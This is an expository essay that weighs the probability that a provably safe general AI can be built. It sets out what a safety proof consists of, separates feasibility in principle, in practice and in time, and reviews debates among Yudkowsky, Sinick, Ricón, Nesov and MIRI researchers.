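# Setting a prior on whether provably safe general AI can be built

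## What "provably safe" means and what would count as achieving it

Provably safe general AI is a proposed AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do and comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety requirement. No one has built such a system. Researchers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can, and the chance of success is hard to estimate because there are no earlier cases to count. Any estimate also requires a definition of success, since people use the same terms for goals of very different difficulty.

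### Friendly AI and the demand for proof

An older name for the goal is Friendly AI, meaning a general AI whose effects are reliably good for humans. The Singularity Institute published an early book-length treatment, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Yudkowsky defined the term by outward behaviour ("human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions") and applied it to any AI that could make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including AI far beyond the human level. He left the internal design open, except that a designer could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would fail in the long run.

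That definition does not require a proof. The stricter attitude came a little later. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky looked back, in late 2002, at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have been fatal. He decided that the only rule that could have saved him was not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. This rule requires knowledge in advance, but not yet a proof.

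The idea of using theorems came from thinking about self-modification. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) observed that an AI that improves itself may need to make a million changes to its own code without a single catastrophic one. Suppose each change carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals. The chance that the goals survive all million changes is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. Even testing good enough to reduce the error rate to one in a million would therefore fail to preserve the goals more often than not.

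The reliability of a proof does not decay in this way. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes a 2005 mailing-list comment in which Yudkowsky pointed out that, if the axiom system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He had machine-checked proofs in mind, since a person checking ten thousand steps could tire and miss an error. Any remaining doubt is about the axioms and does not grow with the number of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) was presented with the same rationale, which was to remove the separate chance of disaster at each self-modification. The paper's announcement expressly disclaimed any hope of absolute safety.

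By then the Singularity Institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and turn to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that this had been a goal for roughly a decade. The work began in small workshops, with four participants in November 2012 and twelve the following April. MIRI divided the open problems into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state precisely (how to extrapolate human values, for instance), and maths problems, which a mathematician could work on without any interest in AI. One of the maths problems was the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for a system that has to prove its own successor trustworthy. MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would eventually become maths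 problems, as the problem of defining information had through Claude Shannon's work. That hope matters for provable safety because a claim has to be stated precisely before anyone can prove it.

The demand has continued beyond that programme's first phase and spread outside MIRI. *Provably safe systems* (2023) is a manifesto against what its authors saw as resignation among researchers who treat advanced AI as a black box. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) set out a plan to pair scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, written for ARIA, a British government research funder. MIRI's original line of work also continues. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched results for agents that weigh probabilities, whereas the 2013 agents had to prove things outright.

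### The parts of a safety proof

A system is provably safe when there is a mathematical proof that the system, as described, meets a stated safety specification under stated assumptions. Such a proof has four parts, which a small example can show. The maker of a program that controls an electric heater might want to prove that the room never gets hotter than 25 °C.

- The specification is the formal statement of what counts as safe. Here: at every moment, the room is at 25 °C or below.
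- The description of the system is the program. Once a minute, read the sensor. If it reads below 24 °C, run the heater for the next minute; otherwise keep the heater off.
- The world model is the formal description of the environment. The sensor is never wrong by more than half a degree, a running heater warms the room by at most half a degree a minute, the room does not warm up while the heater is off, and it starts at 25 °C or below.
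- The derivation links the other parts. Suppose the room is at or below 25 °C at some check. If the sensor reads below 24, the true temperature is below 24.5, and a minute of heating leaves it below 25. If the sensor reads 24 or more, the heater stays off and the room does not warm. Either way the room remains within the limit until the next check, where the same reasoning applies again. It starts within the limit, so by induction it stays there.

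The maker has proved that the world model W and the program P together imply the specification S, but has not proved W. The room can still overheat if afternoon sun warms it while the heater is off, if a sensor beside a draughty door reads two degrees low, or if the switch sticks and the physical heater no longer does what the program describes. The theorem remains true in all these cases. The specification is also inadequate, because a heater that never comes on satisfies it and lets the pipes freeze.

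Cryptographers have had the same problems, and MIRI used their experience to explain why the word "provable" misleads people. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers efficiently. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the scheme's security rests on an assumption. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, a possibility the formal requirements had left out. Attackers can also learn secrets from the power a chip draws, which the mathematics usually leaves out. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof in 2007, but two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned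 out to contain an error.

Every part is harder for a general AI. MIRI expected the specification to be much harder than anything in computer security, because it involves a lot of philosophy. Describing the system is also hard when it is a neural network, because nobody designed its workings by hand. *Provably safe systems* proposes using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally, and distilling the findings into a formal representation that researchers can reason about.

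The heater's world model needed only four facts about a room. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* is founded partly on the belief that people will eventually be able to build human-auditable models of all the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. That looked far off in 2015, when *MIRI's Approach* said that nobody knew how to write a program whose only goal was to make as much diamond as possible, even given a computer the size of Jupiter. The program would have to locate carbon atoms inside its own model of the world, and keep locating them after it had revised its physics.

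### What the proof would be about

MIRI's staff and supporters have long complained that "provably friendly" misdescribes what they want. MIRI says its staff try to avoid the phrase because no one can be fully certain that a formal specification captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof is free of mistakes. The proofs they had in mind were meant to raise confidence in an AI and concerned its internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. Yudkowsky and colleagues had made the same distinction about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. They argued that inspecting the program cannot establish that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but might establish that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. MIRI also did not expect to verify a whole general AI, and raised the possibility that only the top layer of control would be open to formal proof.

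The complaint states the aim fairly, but Yudkowsky's earlier writing was a source of the misreading. A year after publication, MIRI added a note listing passages that a reader had found. In one, from October 2008, Yudkowsky used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. In another, from December 2008, he described provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modification as part of the only route he could see to a Friendly AI.

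So "achieving it" covers a wide range of results, including trivial ones such as proving that a program that never produces any output is harmless. For a proof to matter here, the system has to be a working general AI, the specification has to exclude the outcomes people fear, and the assumptions have to be ones that could hold where the system runs. All of these are matters of degree. Proving that an AI's goals survive its own rewriting requires much less than proving that it will not cause a catastrophe, so someone who would accept the first proof should give a higher probability to success. A system could meet that standard and still not be Friendly, if the goals it preserves are bad.

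### Guarantees and bounds

The heater's proof is a deductive guarantee, which rules out failure in every case the assumptions allow. Another kind of theorem is proved just as strictly but only puts an upper bound on the probability of failure, so it can rest on weaker assumptions. Suppose the maker cannot promise that the sensor is always accurate to half a degree, only that the chance of a larger error is at most one in a billion at each reading. The room can overheat only if at least one reading is off by more than half a degree. With one reading a minute, or 525,600 a year, the chance of overheating within the year is therefore at most 525,600 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.05 per cent.

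A proved bound is also different from a good test record. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a meeting at which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, put it to Yudkowsky that he did not really trust statistical guarantees of any sort. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them to do what they actually guarantee. If a thousand trials really are independent draws from one barrel, they support a conclusion about the next draw from that barrel. A superintelligent system at large in the world would not be a draw from the barrel its tests came from, and he doubted that testing alone could justify even 90 per cent confidence in it. A sound 99.99999 per cent he would happily take. On this evidence the leading advocate of proof would accept a bound in place of a guarantee, and his quarrel with Steinhardt was over what testing can support. (Whether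 proof is needed at all is a separate dispute.)

Both sorts of theorem depend on their assumptions, which limits the confidence they can justify. Let ε be the proved bound, and let δ be the chance that an assumption is false or the proof contains a mistake. The overall chance of failure is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, ε hardly matters, and further work on the theorem is worth much less than further work on the world model. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* similarly argues that mathematical proofs in general are unreliable enough in practice to limit confidence in anything that depends on them.

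### Three claims about feasibility

Even after people settle on a specification and a kind of theorem, "it can be done" has three readings.

1. Feasible in principle: such a system and its proof exist as mathematical objects, whether or not anybody ever finds them.
2. Feasible in practice: people or their tools could find them, with no deadline.
3. Feasible in time: people or their tools could find them before unproven general AI is in use.

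Anything feasible in time is feasible in practice, and anything feasible in practice is feasible in principle, so a consistent person's probabilities cannot increase from one claim to the next down the list. They can fall steeply, though, and someone could consistently rate the three claims at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02. That person believes there is a one in three chance that people could find the system and proof if they exist (0.3 ÷ 0.9), and about a one in fifteen chance that people could find them before the deadline if they could find them at all (0.02 ÷ 0.3).

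Perfect chess is feasible in principle but remains out of reach in practice. *MIRI's Approach* recounts that Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could play it by working through the complete tree of possible games. Forty-six years later, Deep Blue reached championship strength without searching anything close to the complete tree. For provably safe AI, the limits that theorems set mostly affect the claim about principle, while the claim about time depends heavily on how fast other people build general AI without a proof. One reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* commented in 2008 that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful general AI. That is a reason to assign a low probability to the third claim, about time, but not to the first, about principle.

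Two people who assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 to "provably safe AI is possible" may therefore mean different things by it and agree about everything. A probability, or an argument for raising or lowering it, is of little use until the person giving it specifies the claim.

### Priors, evidence and examples from nature

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting a particular body of evidence. The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly the evidence bears on the claim: it is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

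posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a man coming home thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that his flatmate is in, which is odds of 1 to 3. In the hall he sees her bicycle, which is there on 90 per cent of the evenings when she is in and 30 per cent of the evenings when she is out. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. Multiplying 1/3 by 3 gives even odds, so he should now put the chance at 50 per cent. If the bicycle were there equally often either way, the ratio would be 1 and he should stay at 25 per cent. His initial 25 per cent came from living with her and seeing how often she was in on earlier evenings, not from Bayes' rule.

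Nobody has a record of earlier attempts at general AI, some with a safety proof and some without. Inventors who lacked such a record have sometimes had an example instead. An existence proof, as the term is used here, is an actual instance that shows something is possible, not a formal derivation. A natural model is a working example in nature that designers can learn from. An existence proof may teach designers very little, as with a sealed machine that nobody can look inside. Birds were both an existence proof and a natural model for flight, since they showed that a creature heavier than air could fly and people could watch how they did it. Human brains are both for general intelligence. They are neither for general intelligence with a proof of safety, because no brain comes with a specification or a proof that it meets one, and humans are not reliably safe anyway.

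## The argument that there is no natural model to learn from

Human brains are a natural model for general intelligence but not for provable safety, so a sceptic can argue that people who want a safety proof will probably fail.

1. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, and designers can study them.
2. Nothing in nature comes with a proof of its own safety.
3. Anyone who wants to build a provably safe general AI therefore needs new concepts, and has no working example to guide the search for them.
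4. People seldom find concepts of that kind.
5. So provably safe general AI is improbable, or at least much less probable than general AI.

The conclusion follows only if people seldom find such concepts, a claim that usually goes unstated. Part of the milder conclusion follows from logic alone, because a provably safe general AI is a general AI and so cannot be more probable than general AI. Its probability is the probability of general AI multiplied by the probability that, given general AI, a version with a safety proof is also possible. If those probabilities are 95 per cent and 40 per cent, the combined probability is 38 per cent. To get from "less probable" to "much less probable", a sceptic has to show that the 40 per cent is far too high.

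### Where the argument comes from

The list collects points that several people made separately, mostly on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. One early critic there, multifoliaterose, seems to have been Jonah Sinick, since a "Jonah S." commenting on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) said he wrote one of multifoliaterose's posts.

In *Other Existential Risks* (2010), Multifoliaterose disagreed with Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum. Nesov held that humanity must eventually build a Friendly AI to survive in the long run, and so might as well concentrate on it now. Multifoliaterose saw some merit in this, but thought the work would take too much effort away from nearer dangers. Their disagreement was about priorities, and the post does not claim that the lack of a natural example makes Friendly AI improbable. In another discussion, Nesov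 left the matter open, writing that attention to the problem would lead to technical progress "if it's possible at all".

The comments under *Other Existential Risks* show how a natural model can make general AI seem more likely. One reader reasoned that even if every other approach to AI stalled, people could still simulate a human brain once they had good enough scanning technology and enough computing power. Carl Shulman added that brain imaging was likely to improve by further orders of magnitude and reveal at least something about how the brain works, so he had reason to expect AI reasonably soon after such tools came into use. On this view, the probability of general AI is at least as high as the probability that copying the brain works. Provably safe AI has no such minimum, because copying a brain does not produce a proof of safety.

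It is less clear how much engineers have learned from the brain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that some deep learning systems develop internal representations much like those in the corresponding regions of the cortex. If this happens without anyone copying the cortex, then the brain has done more to show that general intelligence is possible than to show how to build it, and the builders of general AI have had less of a head start than the argument implies.

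### Sinick and Yudkowsky on searching without a guide

In 2013 Sinick and Yudkowsky argued in the comments under the announcement of the tiling agents paper, which dealt with an idealised AI that has to trust its own successors. Sinick doubted that work on such a model would ever help with a real AI. He was questioning whether MIRI's research was useful, not whether a safety proof was possible, but his reasons are the best available support for the idea that people without an example to learn from have nothing to guide their search.

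His main reason was that there might be 10^10 distinct models of AI, all about equally likely to describe what people end up building, so work on any one of them had a tiny chance of being relevant. As alternatives to MIRI's model, he offered the Chinese economy, which in a sense improves itself, and a chess program that adjusts its scoring rules according to which ones win games. He asked why a theorem about MIRI's agents was more likely to help than a theorem about either of those.

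Yudkowsky answered that, by the same reasoning, AI researchers had done no useful work for sixty years, since they had always faced a vast number of possible designs. He said that every new program is unique but the ideas behind programs carry over, and that research is not like guessing a single password. He accepted the economic example and used it to support his own view. If somebody showed how one economy could build another while deriving all its prices from a constant set of prices on intrinsic goods, he would count that as an interesting new angle on how a system can keep its goals while changing itself. He also cited AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run, as having been useful because critics could state exactly what was wrong with it.

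Suppose there are N equally likely models, and a result about one of them holds for m of them. The chance that the result turns out to be relevant is then m/N. If N is ten billion, the chance is one in ten billion only if the result applies to no other model. If the result holds for one model in every hundred, the chance is 1 per cent whether N is a thousand or ten billion. The size of Sinick's number therefore matters much less than the share of models to which a typical result applies, and neither man estimated that share.

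Later events give each of them some support. MIRI's ideas did carry over from agents that have to prove things outright to the agents that weigh probabilities in the work of Demski and his co-authors. But both kinds of agent are mathematical idealisations, and the most capable AI systems have turned out to be large neural networks. Sinick had asked in the same thread why mathematical logic was the right field to study, rather than game theory or neural networks.

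Sinick was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's point about sixty years of progress, because he thought the researchers behind it could experiment in a way that MIRI could not. The engineers who designed the first bridges had trillions of combinations of materials and design features to consider, most of which would have failed. Discovering that one material is too weak for any design rules out every combination that includes it. If each experiment ruled out half of the remaining candidates, thirty-four experiments would reduce ten billion to one. Sinick named general relativity as one of the few successful theories that people had created without much empirical investigation. He expected AI developers to rely on experiments, as the bridge builders had.

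This is a good account of how people search large spaces, but it weakens the argument from the missing natural model. Sinick says the bridge builders narrowed their search by testing materials, and he gives no role to any example in nature. Experiment can take the place of a natural model, so the argument works only if people looking for a safety proof lack both.

Failed proofs do give them one source of feedback. Yudkowsky said the tiling paper was meant to be used this way. Its design separates the part of the AI that suggests actions from the part that verifies them, and once it was written down, people could see that the separation would not work for agents that reason with probabilities. He would consider the effort fully worthwhile if somebody listed five important properties the design lacked. But a failed proof shows only that a conclusion does not follow from certain assumptions,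 not whether those assumptions fit a real machine. Before general AI exists, researchers therefore get plenty of feedback on the derivation but very little on the description of the system, and Sinick's complaint applies much more strongly to the description.

The two also disagreed about what can be inferred about general AI from humans. Sinick said that humans are essentially the only known case of general intelligence, so it is natural to start by assuming that the first general AI will resemble them inside. His best guess, which he was not confident of, was that it would have many interacting specialised modules and no mathematically defined goal. Elsewhere in the thread he observed that humans are the most intelligent beings known and do not use mathematical logic. Yudkowsky replied that inventors had given some early flying machines feathers and beaks, with poor results. He called the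 idea that humans are the only example "generally sterile", and thought he might have given his reasons in an old paper that he now considered mostly obsolete.

That paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), is a little awkward for him because it breaks general intelligence down into "interdependent internally specialized processes", which is close to the picture he was dismissing in 2013. Its discussion of probable differences between humans and AIs, and of advantages that other minds could have over evolved ones, fits his remark about feathers better.

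The remark supports less than he needed. It shows that a natural model can mislead people who copy the wrong features, so having one is a smaller advantage than it seems. But the would-be aviators with their feathers at least knew that flight was possible, while people working on provable safety do not know whether it can be achieved.

Another participant defended logic on different grounds. He said that humans reason without really understanding reasoning, and that since ancient times people have tried to understand things by formalising them. Sinick objected that a person can make a window shade without knowing how it blocks light, and still know that it will. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks understanding is always necessary, but it does not help much here, because proving that an AI is safe requires the kind of understanding that the owner of a window shade can do without. A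 general AI is also harder to check than a shade.

Sinick thought that progress on making the first general AI safe would become much more feasible once people could see more clearly what it would look like. On his account, the lack of guidance is temporary, and the sensible response is to wait.

### Ricón on technology that starts without a proof

José Luis Ricón came closer to saying that proof is unattainable. In 2016, he wrote on his blog, Nintil, that he did not see how a superintelligence could be proved or designed to be friendly "everywhere and always". He based this partly on a theorem of Shane Legg's about powerful prediction algorithms and partly on the history of technology. He said that technological progress rarely, if ever, begins with a proof that something works. The first Industrial Revolution began with tinkering, without much input from science.

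He believed that inventors build things without first simulating the full physics of the problem or proving the design correct, though he did not think trial and error could achieve every goal. He expected the first superintelligence to arrive in the same way, as a surprise to someone who was toying with advanced machine-learning code or trying to make a practical version of AIXI or Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The Gödel machine is an odd example, because it is designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

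Ricón's observation is about the order in which things happen. If he is right, the first general AI will probably not have a safety proof. It does not follow that nobody could supply one afterwards, and bridges again suggest that somebody might. Sinick described early engineers finding out by experiment which materials would hold. Ricón, answering a comment on his post, described modern engineers who calculate the loads on a bridge, multiply them by 1.5 or so, and design for the larger figure. The calculation came to bridges late, but it came. (He doubted that anyone could find a similar safety margin for a machine that might decide to change its own goals.)

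The rest of his case does not depend on proof being impossible. He argued that even if one team had a provably friendly design, another team could ignore it, and the first team's AI would not have time to stop them. He concluded that an unproven superintelligence would exist sooner or later, whatever Friendly AI researchers achieved. This is a serious worry about whether a proof would protect anyone, but it does not make a proof harder to find.

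A reader of Nintil pointed out that researchers don't have to prove that an AI will be powerful, only that it will be safe if it is. He cited work by MIRI on idealised agents that can read each other's source code. These agents provably cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Ricón still saw a big gap between simple agents in simple situations and a general AI, and suggested that friendliness might be provable for the simple agents but not for complex ones.

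He was more than 86 per cent sure, and ready to bet, that no reasonable way of making AI safe would come along, leaving aside methods that keep it confined. A safety proof for an unconfined AI would be one such way, so he must have given it less than 14 per cent. He later added a note to the post saying he had become more optimistic about the possibility of Friendly AI. The note is a reason not to quote that figure as his settled view, but he did not date or explain it, so it gives others no reason to change their own estimates.

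### Whether humans are a model of safe values

If nature offered a good example of a mind with safe and stable values, designers could study it and then try to prove that a system built along the same lines is safe. Humans are the model for intelligence, so it matters whether they are also a model for benevolence.

Some people think humans provide a natural model, up to a point. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that humans are a neglected source of evidence about alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. People grow up to care about particular things in the world, including other people, and some learning process in the brain must cause this. Humans even seem to handle the difficulty in MIRI's diamond example, which is keeping a goal when one's understanding of physics changes. A child who learns that her friends are made of atoms does not stop caring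 about them.

People can also resist changes to their values. Ricón wrote that he would gladly take a cheap pill to stop Spanish omelette from making him sick, but would never take one that made him think it good to kill people in pursuit of his interests, even though he noted that treating killing as just another option would be to his advantage. Sinick said that the Chinese economy behaves as though its goal were to raise GDP, and that it had become better at keeping to that goal as it grew. He expected AI to be similar by default. If the chance of losing the goal were 0.01 at the first change, 0.001 at the next, and so on, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent over any number of changes. Another participant asked why the risks should fall like that without outside help, and Sinick's only evidence was the economy.

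Others on LessWrong have proposed building on human motives directly. They argue that someone who fully understood the brain's algorithms would know how to build an AI about as well-meaning as a person. Such an AI might have more time to think and a larger working memory, and one supporter asked readers whether they would expect those advantages to turn their own motives malign. In another version, people build an AI somewhat better than themselves by present moral standards, that AI builds a better one, and so on. A critic replied that anyone who understood the brain well enough to make a safe, enhanced copy would know enough to design something better from scratch. In the version with many generations, small chances of error at each step also add up, which is the problem that first led Yudkowsky to theorems.

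A larger problem is that humans with a lot of power are a poor model of safety. Sinick expected the first general AI to resemble a human internally, but still thought there was a serious danger that its values would be unrelated to ours or would drift. Nesov described friendliness as the problem of preserving human preference. If he is right, a natural model would have to be a powerful mind that reliably preserves human preference, and nature has not yet produced one.

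One sceptic compared humans facing general AI to chimpanzees, which have no hope of making humans safe for chimpanzees. The usual answer is that chimpanzees did not and could not build humans. Designers who choose how a mind works have an advantage over animals that only live alongside it, although nobody has shown that this advantage is enough.

Even if a woman's values were perfectly benevolent and never changed, copying her brain would not produce a proof of safety. An engineer who made an exact copy would have a Friendly AI, but no formal specification of her benevolence. A scan would describe the system by listing billions of neurons and their connections, which is hardly a form that anyone could reason from. The engineer would also have to write a world model covering the situations the copy might meet, and then a derivation connecting the specification, the system description and the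 world model. The example would encourage the engineer and might suggest what the specification should contain, but the whole proof would still have to be written.

The same is true of every proof anyone has written. No triangle in nature comes with a proof about its angles, and no warm room comes with a proof like the one for the heater. If the lack of a natural proof made success improbable, it would have made those proofs improbable too. The second step of the argument is true but almost useless on its own, because it applies equally to proofs that people found easily and proofs they never found. A more careful sceptic would say that nature contains no reliably safe general intelligence, so nobody knows what the thing to be proved safe would look like. That is a real disadvantage, though it concerns the system more than the proof.

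### Slower or improbable

All of this bears on the usually unstated step that people seldom find concepts without an example to guide them. Sinick's reasons show that such a search is hard, and Ricón's show that the proof is likely to come after the machine, but neither shows that the search fails. If the lack of a model only makes people slower, the fourth step is false, and the conclusion depends on which claim about feasibility a person has in mind.

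The argument has no bearing on feasibility in principle, because having an example to learn from does not affect whether a system and its proof exist as mathematical objects. Slow progress can matter for the other two claims, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose a safety proof exists, and researchers with a good model would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any given year, while researchers without one have a 1 per cent chance. The chance of success within n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n, where r is the yearly chance.

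| Time available | With a model (10% a year) | Without a model (1% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 88% | 18% |
| 300 years | nearly 100% | 95% |

A search that goes ten times more slowly still nearly always succeeds within three centuries, but it usually fails within twenty years. So a person who accepts only that the search is slower has little reason to doubt that provable safety is feasible in practice, where there is no deadline, but a strong reason to doubt that it is feasible in time. A sceptic who thinks it is unlikely to be feasible even in practice needs a further premise, such as that the necessary concepts are beyond human ability or that people will give up looking.

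The brain, as a natural model of intelligence, may also bring forward the date by which a safety proof is needed, because whatever people learn from it helps them to build general AI, with or without a proof.

We can apply the same calculation to Sinick's advice to wait for a clearer view of the first general AI. Suppose unproven general AI comes into use after twenty years, and researchers' yearly chance of finding a proof rises from 1 to 10 per cent once they can see what it will look like. If they can see this five years ahead, the chance of a proof in time is about 49 per cent. With only one year's notice it is about 26 per cent, and if the design never becomes clear it is 18 per cent. The value of his advice depends mostly on how much notice people get, which he did not estimate. He did think there was strong evidence that general AI would not arrive within twenty years of 2013, which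 left people plenty of time to take an interest in making it safe, but even after a long wait, its design could still become clear only shortly before it arrives.

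## The argument that it is possible and deserves a substantial probability

A person can give provably safe general AI a substantial probability while accepting that researchers have no working example to copy. The usual reasons are that nothing known forbids it and that hardly anyone has tried to build it. These reasons support different claims about feasibility, and the probabilities people quote alongside them often concern something else, such as a single organisation's prospects.

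### Possible in principle

Nesov wrote in a parenthesis that Friendly AI was of course possible in principle, "by its very problem statement", though achieving it might be harder than humanity growing up by itself. He was replying to another LessWrong reader, who had suggested that Friendly AI might be impossible, in which case humanity's only hope would be to avoid building any superhuman AI. Nesov said that an institute that discovered it was impossible ought to publish the case and campaign for a ban.

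When a reader asked Nesov to rephrase this, he explained that a Friendly AI is a device for producing good outcomes. Humanity is already such a device, to some extent, and a Friendly AI is an attempt to do the same job more efficiently. On this definition, a Friendly AI only has to do better than humanity, which is logically possible. But the best possible machine might still be dangerous, and the definition does not require a proof of safety. Nesov also allowed that people might never manage, in practice, to build anything much better than humanity. In that case, he thought, they should let the future play out and guard it against known dangers such as general AI with arbitrary goals.

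Yudkowsky gave a different reason in a LessWrong discussion that Peter Hurford started, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013). He thought that eternal life may be impossible if physical law is what it appears to be, but he did not put Friendly AI in the same class. No known law of physics forbids a safe general AI in the way that conservation of energy forbids an engine that runs forever without fuel. This removes what would have been the best reason for a probability near zero, but it does not show that a proof of safety exists, because the limits on proofs come from mathematics. For example, a machine could behave safely in every situation it met, and the shortest proof of this could still be too long for anyone to find.

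A better reason for optimism is that designers can choose which program to build. Suppose a company wants to be sure that a program never reveals a customer's password. It may never be sure about an old program of a million tangled lines, but it can write a new one that cannot read the password, and then the proof takes one line. Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide such questions for every possible program, but a designer can still prove something about one well-chosen program.

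Using this freedom can remove functions that a program needs. A program that cannot read the password, for example, cannot check it when the customer logs in. A general AI has to do roughly everything that people do, so its designers cannot leave out whatever is hard to analyse. Nobody knows whether any design is both general and easy to reason about. The freedom still makes building a provably safe AI more feasible in practice, because researchers need only one such design and can look where proofs are easiest.

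It gives much less support to the claim that provably safe general AI can be built in time. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the meeting with Steinhardt, one participant said the quickest route to general AI was probably a massive "kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms, with an architecture very different from anything people would build from the ground up with safety in mind. A team that chose a provable design would therefore give up the quickest route, while its competitors could still take it.

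### An important problem need not be a hard one

Yudkowsky also asked why anybody would doubt that paying for workshops and then for researchers would lead to progress if this were an ordinary maths problem with little depending on it. He thought people were wrongly inferring the problem's difficulty from its importance. He also said that few people were working on it (it was "not a well-tugged rope"), so an extra person would add more than in a crowded field.

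Many people try to solve important problems, so a problem that none of them has solved is probably hard. Yudkowsky disliked this inference but recognised that it is often reasonable. He thought that too few people had tried to solve this problem for it to apply.

How far failure should lower the probability that a problem is manageable depends on how many teams have tried. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be manageable, with a serious team having a 50 per cent chance of solving it, or very hard, with a team having a 1 per cent chance. If nobody has tried, the probability that it is manageable stays at 50 per cent, but that figure was assumed at the start. It falls to 34 per cent after one failure and to about 0.1 per cent after ten independent failures. So Yudkowsky has a good answer to people who treat an unsolved problem as a hard one, but his answer does not provide a starting probability.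 It also gets weaker as more people work on the problem, and Dalrymple and others outside MIRI have since joined in.

A participant called Furcas replied that progress was likely but success was not. Furcas said that researchers have only one chance to get Friendly AI right and are racing people with the easier job of building any general AI, so being 80 per cent of the way there would be no use if the others finished first. Another participant pointed out that the world's economy already relied on encryption schemes that nobody had proved secure. He added that a provably correct compiler for C had appeared only recently, and that a compiler bug could ruin a Friendly AI even if its source code was perfect. Both objections are about time, and neither rules out somebody eventually finding a proof.

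MIRI's experience fits the distinction between progress and success. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Scott Garrabrant soon developed logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. In October 2016 Soares counted this as serious progress on two of the five problems, and maybe three. He still guessed that humanity had a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars.

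### What "medium" meant

Hurford asked what MIRI's "medium probability" was based on and how MIRI defined success. Yudkowsky said the most obvious form of success was actually constructing a Friendly AI, though he would not count his life wasted if others picked up the work after MIRI was gone. He gave no figure and wrote that he honestly hadn't a clue how to estimate such a probability.

Soares explained the phrase three years later. He thought it came from old arguments about Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Yudkowsky had invented the example to illustrate a fallacy. In those arguments, people distinguished probabilities they could ignore, such as the chance of winning a lottery, from ones that should affect their plans, such as 1 or 10 per cent. Soares was content to call 1 or 10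 per cent "medium" when compared with a lottery and "small" elsewhere. He thought MIRI had a more than 1 per cent chance of ensuring that the first general AI designs are easy to align, and called these odds less than stellar.

Yudkowsky's thresholds were lower. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he rejected planning a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff, unless the person had underestimated the chance. In a comment headed *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he promised to disown any case for MIRI that gave Friendly AI no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. These are rules about which projects deserve a person's effort, and he did not derive them from anything about AI. A reader who takes "medium" to mean "about even" overstates the claim by a factor of five to fifty.

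Yudkowsky's example of an underestimated chance was the nuclear chain reaction, which Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi to take seriously. Fermi thought it about 90 per cent likely that chain reactions were impossible or unworkable, and later oversaw the building of the first reactor. One reader defended Fermi's figure by arguing that ordinary matter is stable and the Earth had not already exploded in a chain reaction. This is close to the argument from the missing natural model, and here it supported the wrong conclusion. But Yudkowsky chose the example knowing how it had turned out, so it cannot show that low estimates of this kind are usually mistaken.

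### Feasibility, success and one group's share

The people arguing about "medium" were often discussing different probabilities:

- that the goal is feasible in practice;
- that someone reaches it in time, if it is feasible;
- that one organisation makes the difference, if someone reaches it.

In *What is the probability that is FAI is possible times the probability*, a commenter asked for the chance that Friendly AI is possible multiplied by the chance that people can achieve it before general AI. This separated feasibility from success, which few others did as carefully.

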